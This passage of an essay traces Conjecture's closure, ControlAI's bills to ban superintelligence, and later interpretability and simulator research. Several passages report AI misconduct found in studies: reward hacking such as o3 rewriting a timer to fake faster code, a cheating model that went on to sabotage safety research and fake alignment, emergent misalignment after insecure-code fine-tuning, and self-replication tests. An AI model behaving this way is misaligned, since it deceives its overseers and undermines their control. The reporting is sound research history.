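ControlAI (2026) reported in March that one supporter had submitted an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. The amendment described superintelligent AI as able to compromise national security and escape human oversight. In July, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading a push through ControlAI to have AI formally recognized as a national and global security threat.

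### The company closes

In March 2026, four years after he co-founded Conjecture, Leahy announced in a retrospective that the project was ending. He was joining ControlAI as its US director.

ControlAI said in its *2025 Impact report* that it would do much more in the United States and set up in every other G7 country. Leahy could bring experience building large language models and giving several years of interviews and testimony about their dangers.

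His move also fits the view the company held by December 2024 that its technical plan depended on political success. But a ban could be worth having even if cognitive emulation never worked.

The advocacy could continue without the company because ControlAI already had its own donors and did not need to sell AI products or earn investors a return.

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

The campaign's most concrete results came that September. On the 8th, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. ControlAI had written it, and Sobel thanked the group in his speech.

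The British bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can get around or disable the human authorities responsible for it. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would also restrict work leading up to such systems, with fines or prison for offenders. The government would have to seek an international agreement on a global ban.

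Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning it did not come from the government. Such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on the 23rd. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also:

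- pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules
- require federal approval before anyone could deploy such systems
- allow prison sentences of up to twenty years for some violations

ControlAI had a smaller part in this bill. Ji originally wrote in a headline that the group had drafted it, but later corrected this, citing TIME's report that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". Sanders had also called for a pause on advanced AI before he announced the ban. ControlAI probably influenced his proposal, but it was not solely responsible for his interest.

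Several employees of leading AI companies supported the American bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself rather than the company. However, Republicans controlled Congress, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass. By early October, neither country had enacted a ban.

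President Trump took the opposite position. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He may not have meant superintelligence in the usual sense, since he also said that American government documents would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. But he was clear that he did not want to slow the industry down.

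### Arguments against a ban

In February 2023, Conjecture listed eight arguments its staff kept hearing for racing ahead. It did not answer them in that list, but its leaders and ControlAI later replied to several.

The most persistent objection is that if one country stops, a worse one will get there first. Leahy replied before the 2023 summit that if people build systems that outdo humans at politics, business and science but can't control them, "the future belongs to them, not us". On this view, nobody wins the race. But a government may think it has a good chance of keeping control. Even one that thinks its chance is poor may prefer to go first if it is sure that a rival will build the system anyway, since it gains nothing by leaving the attempt to someone it trusts less. Warnings alone don't remove that incentive, because the government also needs some assurance that its rivals have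 stopped.

Miotti has conceded part of this, telling TIME that a national bill would not solve the problem of someone developing superintelligence elsewhere. The campaigners propose to begin with national bans and then negotiate a treaty. The British bill includes a duty to seek one. The American bill would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Neither provision could make China or any other country agree.

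Other critics would rather build stronger AI and then use it to work on safety. ControlAI replies that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably, a much stronger claim than that nobody yet knows how. Conjecture's leaders had themselves wanted AI to help with alignment research, but not systems with no known limits. The disagreement is about how capable an ordinary model can become before it is too dangerous to use, which nobody has measured.

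Delay could also make a later breakthrough more dangerous. If chips keep improving during a ban, the first AGI will have more computing power available. A limit on training doesn't fully solve this, because people could keep making and buying chips for other purposes. Governments would also have to track chips for as long as the ban lasted.

Some people had told Conjecture that it might be better to let a large accident happen, so that the public and policymakers would take AGI seriously. Others thought policymakers understood too little to intervene. ControlAI's briefings respond to both views by trying to explain the danger before an accident. The signatures show that many lawmakers will take a public position after a short explanation, but not that a legislature can write workable rules.

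The American bill shows how hard that is. In their first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed to prohibit any AI that could match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. A court could perhaps have decided that the definition covered a product already on sale.

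Ji objected that the wording on modification could also expose developers who publish their models for others to download and change. Ji added that twenty years was twice the sentence for unlawfully possessing nuclear material. By 23 September, Sanders and Casar were describing superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is narrower because matching human abilities is no longer enough. But a regulator would still have to decide which domains to count and how to test safely whether a system could disempower humanity.

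## Where the two lines of research went after Conjecture

Neither interpretability nor simulator research had a clear place in Conjecture's plan after it turned to cognitive emulation. janus had left by the end of 2022, about two months before the company announced the new direction, and does not seem to have explained the departure publicly. Many of the interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, left after the announcement, and some soon found places to continue the same work. The simulator view also spread, but mostly through people who already had broader jobs.

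### New jobs for the interpretability team

Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research in 2023 and became its chief strategy officer. Dan Braun, who had worked with him on polytopes and sparse autoencoders, was a founding member and its lead engineer. Braun writes on his website's *About me* page that Apollo uses interpretability and tests of model behaviour to reduce the chance that developers deploy deceptive AI. Sharkey has since moved to Goodfire, where he is a principal investigator, according to *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, a page for applicants to the MATS training programme (formerly SERI MATS).

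Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in April 2025, about five times what Conjecture raised in 2022. Its investors, who included Anthropic, were backing the research itself, whereas Conjecture had hoped to fund this kind of research with unrelated products.

Beren Millidge and Sid Black, who wrote the post on weight matrices, moved further from that research. Millidge co-founded Zyphra, a company that trains its own language models. Black joined the British government's AI Security Institute, where he led a 2025 paper on RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers.

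### Sparse autoencoders on real language models

The December 2022 post had recovered known features from artificial data but got confusing results from a real language model. In September 2023, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, reported clearer results from Pythia, EleutherAI's family of small open models. They had a language model read passages that activated a feature and write an explanation of it. A model then used only the explanation to predict how active the feature would be on other passages. They scored each feature by how closely the predictions matched its real activations. Features from sparse autoencoders generally scored higher than single neurons or directions found by older statistical methods.

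Anthropic published similar results the following month. It studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP and split their activity into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Anthropic trained its autoencoder on billions of activations. The result fits Sharkey's earlier suspicion that Conjecture's autoencoders needed more training, though the two teams also used different models.

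In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in public use, with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions. One feature was active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude said it was the bridge. Like Millidge and Black's edits to GPT-2, this showed that the feature affected what the model wrote.

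In the same study, the researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name all of them. Roughly 65% of the directions in the largest dictionary never activated. Conjecture had treated inactive directions as a sign that a dictionary was big enough, but this dictionary had many and still lacked features for boroughs Claude knew. Anthropic thought better training would reduce the number of inactive directions.

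OpenAI built an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 that June. When they replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore left out much of what GPT-4 used.

### Doubts about the method

In March 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, reported that the autoencoders had failed a practical test. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones worded unlike any in the training examples. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained directly on a model's activations. If an autoencoder has found the model's real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of its features should do about as well, and perhaps handle unfamiliar wording better. That probe did worse, while the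 ordinary probe was close to perfect. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The comparison covered one kind of task, which favoured the simpler method because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. An autoencoder can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to label. But detecting known dangers is one of the main intended uses of interpretability, so the result was important.

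Lee Sharkey also had doubts about autoencoder features, and his LessWrong profile includes two posts from August 2024 on their limits. One proposed judging an explanation by its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit both the dictionary and the features active on each input. A huge dictionary can describe each input with very few features, but takes many bits to write down. Counting both discourages researchers from making a dictionary larger just because it produces more specific labels.

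The other post described training a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, which often split into smaller parts. "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis", a 2025 conference paper listed in ML Anthology's *Sharkey, Lee*, developed this work. In the paper's example, a feature for Einstein breaks down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A researcher who changes the size of the dictionary can therefore get different features from the same model. Conjecture had set out in 2022 to find the right units for describing a network, and sparse autoencoders had apparently not found them either.

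In January 2025 Sharkey and his colleagues proposed splitting up the weights instead. Their method, parameter decomposition, writes all of a network's parameters as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The new method trains parts to add up to the original network, to be simple, and to be needed only a few at a time. If one part handles names and another handles dates, removing the dates part should not change how the network processes a sentence about names. Millidge and Black had also split up weights in 2022, but only one matrix at a time, whereas a part in the new method can span several layers. Like sparse autoencoders, the method first succeeded on toy networks. By August 2026, Lee Sharkey of MATS was telling applicants that projects with him should at least draw on parameter decomposition, description length and work on manifolds (curved surfaces within activation space).

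Other groups continued to use sparse autoencoders and methods derived from them. DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 3 models in December 2025, nine months after making them a lower priority. Anthropic developed a related tool, the transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing the input. Researchers using transcoders found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. A tool derived from the interpretability team's work had thus provided some of the evidence of looking ahead that janus and NicholasKees had wanted in "Searching for Search".

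### Predictors at Anthropic

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) took up the simulator view early, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a long theoretical paper dated 19 January 2023. They asked how people could safely use a language model that really was a predictor. Evan Hubinger had begun the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, and was at Anthropic by the time the paper appeared. Two of his co-authors were at universities. The paper credits janus directly and says that the prediction orthogonality thesis "seems basically right".

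The paper's main argument is conceptual and includes no experiments. Hubinger and colleagues compared a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including how people write things down and how developers collect and filter the results. A prompt supplies words that the camera has recorded, and the model infers what sort of world would have produced them.

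A user can only specify observations, not the facts behind them. Writing "this theorem is correct" at the top of a prompt doesn't make the model assume that the theorem is correct, only that somebody wrote the sentence. The model may also draw an unexpected conclusion from an observation. Given a report that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up there might infer that there had been an earthquake.

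Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get useful alignment research by prompting a model to predict the work of very good human researchers. Their main worry was that the model would predict the work of another AI instead, possibly a malicious one. Some invented numbers show why asking for better work makes this more likely. Suppose the model believes that people write 99% of papers and AI writes 1%:

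| Quality requested | Share of human papers that good | Share of AI papers that good | Chance that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| Very high | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

The model only predicts text, but it may predict the output of a system that has the goal of misleading its readers. The proposed remedy was to choose prompts that make a human author much more likely.

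"Conditioning Predictive Models" argued that conditioning a predictive model was the safest known way to get somewhat superhuman work from language models, because prediction is a simple objective and a network might therefore be more likely to learn it as intended. This argument concerns inner alignment, which janus had assumed in "Simulators" without settling whether it would hold. The paper left open whether its framework still fitted models trained with RLHF. It was written outside Conjecture and contained a much more developed safety plan than anything in "Simulators".

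### Role play and small academic papers

The simulator view reached a wider scientific audience in November 2023, when *Nature* published *Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The preprint had come out that May. The paper offers a way to talk about chatbots without treating them as people, and uses janus's vocabulary of simulators and simulacra.

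The paper's main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot has nowhere to keep such a choice unless it writes the object down. Its answers rule out more and more objects, and when the player gives up, it samples one of those left. If the player regenerates that final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the same answers. Shanahan and his colleagues thought that a chatbot likewise maintains a set of possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows.

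In the role-play paper, Shanahan and his co-authors added that they did not mean the roles were explicitly represented inside the network. This avoids much of the confusion "Simulators" caused among readers who took it as a claim about mechanism. Shanahan later used the idea in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), where he cites janus alongside the role-play paper and asks what consciousness could mean for a system with no stable self behind its roles.

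Later work used the simulator idea less carefully. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) used prompts to make a model better at conversation, either by giving it a persona or by having it talk about a character. It credits the earlier role-play paper for the simulator idea, but goes well beyond that paper in saying that all possible simulacra already exist inside the model. The prompts can improve a conversation whether or not this claim is true.

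*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023), a short position paper from the University of Amsterdam, built on the essay more directly. It proposes a "simulator hypothesis", that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the causes of that text. Bereska and Gavves expected dangerous agents to appear either as simulacra or through reinforcement learning. They also suggested basing cognitive emulation on simulacra, since language models already imitate human thinking. Conjecture had wanted to avoid depending on that sort of opaque imitation. Bereska and Gavves also expected successful emulations to have superhuman abilities, whereas Conjecture wanted its systems to stay within human limits.

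The European Research Council supported the Amsterdam paper through a grant for a project called EVA. Public research money could therefore pay for simulator theory, though the grant does not show that anyone had set money aside for it. Other work took place in short programmes. janus and nine others contributed to a seminar series on simulators, and both AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS had participants working on cyborgism in 2023, according to *The Compleat Cybornaut*. These programmes gave people a few months to try an idea, much less than the years of security Conjecture had once hoped to offer.

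janus did not try to turn the view into a school. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a collection of LessWrong comments, janus calls "simulator theory" a phrase "I would never use without scare quotes at this point", with a few exceptions. janus also rejected the choice between predictors and simulators. Sharkey could hire people to improve a method, but there was no comparable task for a team that wanted to improve "Simulators".

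### Training that rewards results

The models had also changed. In 2022 janus could study a base model that OpenAI offered to the public. By 2025 leading developers were giving their models a great deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and long tasks with computer tools. The model writes an attempt, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely:

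J = E[R(x)], with x sampled from the model

Here R(x) is the reward for the attempt x. Unlike prediction training, this can reinforce an early step because it led to success.

Suppose people work carefully on a certain kind of problem 10% of the time and guess the other 90%. Careful work succeeds 80% of the time, and guessing succeeds 30% of the time. A perfect predictor copies these habits and succeeds 35% of the time. A model trained on whether its answers succeed should learn to work carefully nearly every time, bringing its success rate close to 80%, even though this makes it a worse predictor of what people write. The essay's argument that nothing rewards the model for the consequences of its output does not apply to this training.

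In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed how much difference such training could make. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it examples of good answers. During training, the model, named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from solving 15.6% of problems on a difficult American mathematics competition to 71%. It learned to write long solutions and check them, though it sometimes mixed languages, which made its writing hard to read.

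Researchers then disagreed about how much of this ability was new. In April 2025 a group at Tsinghua University let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models often overtook them with hundreds. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| Model | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average solved in one try | Average solved in 100 tries |
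|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| Tuned | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

This is the same tradeoff that worried janus about mode collapse, since a base model gives a Loom user more varied branches to choose from. Researchers at Nvidia reported soon afterwards that models given longer reinforcement learning could solve problems the base model couldn't, no matter how many attempts it made. So training can do more than select from what a base model already writes, although much of the starting material still comes from the base model.

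janus gained access to the GPT-4 base model and found it clearly more intelligent than code-davinci-002, but harder to steer. Once it had inferred what a prompt implied, adding contradictory text often didn't change the direction of its output. It was also good at identifying authors. Given the text of a LessWrong comment, it assigned a probability of about 92% to the right name when the author was Gwern Branwen, and about 6% when it was Beth Barnes. Gwern was an easy case because he had posted more than 11,000 comments there. Another reader asked the public, tuned version of GPT-4 the same question about Gwern's comment and got his name ten times out of ten. Tuning had not removed the ability to infer an author from a text, which is close to the core idea of the simulator view.

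### Characters in tuned models

Some of the best evidence that pretrained characters still matter came from an unexpected fine-tuning result. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over humans. It gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Training on the same code had almost no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write the code, as well as how to write it.

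In June 2025, OpenAI brought the two lines of research together by using a sparse autoencoder to examine this effect. One feature became more active in the misaligned model. In ordinary text, that feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. This is direct evidence that tuning can work through a representation of character that the model acquired from text, though it doesn't show that every tuned behaviour works this way.

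Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, so what cheating implied about the assistant's character seems to have mattered too.

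The training text can affect the assistant's behavior from the start. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding many documents about AI behaving well reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Assistant training weakened this effect but did not remove it. The models were small by 2026 standards and received much less reinforcement learning than a leading commercial model.

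Other behaviour is easier to explain by the reward used in training. METR found in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. Asked to make a program run faster, it once rewrote the timer so that the program appeared fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. Somebody who knew only that the training had rewarded high scores could have predicted the cheating, although one can also describe it as o3 playing the role of a programmer who cheats, since the training text contains plenty of them. For models like o3, the simulator view is at best part of the explanation, and researchers have to find out how large a part for each behaviour.

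Some institutional support for studying characters returned. Anthropic published methods for detecting and controlling traits in 2025, and in early 2026 it set out a "persona selection model", in which a network learns many characters from text and further training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Its researchers had salaries and access to the company's own models. Independent work was much less secure. In 2024 a researcher called ampdot used *Act I*, a crowdfunding page on Manifund, to raise money for a project in which people and several AI models talked in shared chat channels, with janus as the most active human member. Anthropic and OpenAI provided free access to their models, and ampdot estimated that the other models cost $1,500 a month to run. The Cooperative AI Foundation had turned down a grant application, and ampdot had a $3,000 credit-card balance and could not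 pay for food and housing.
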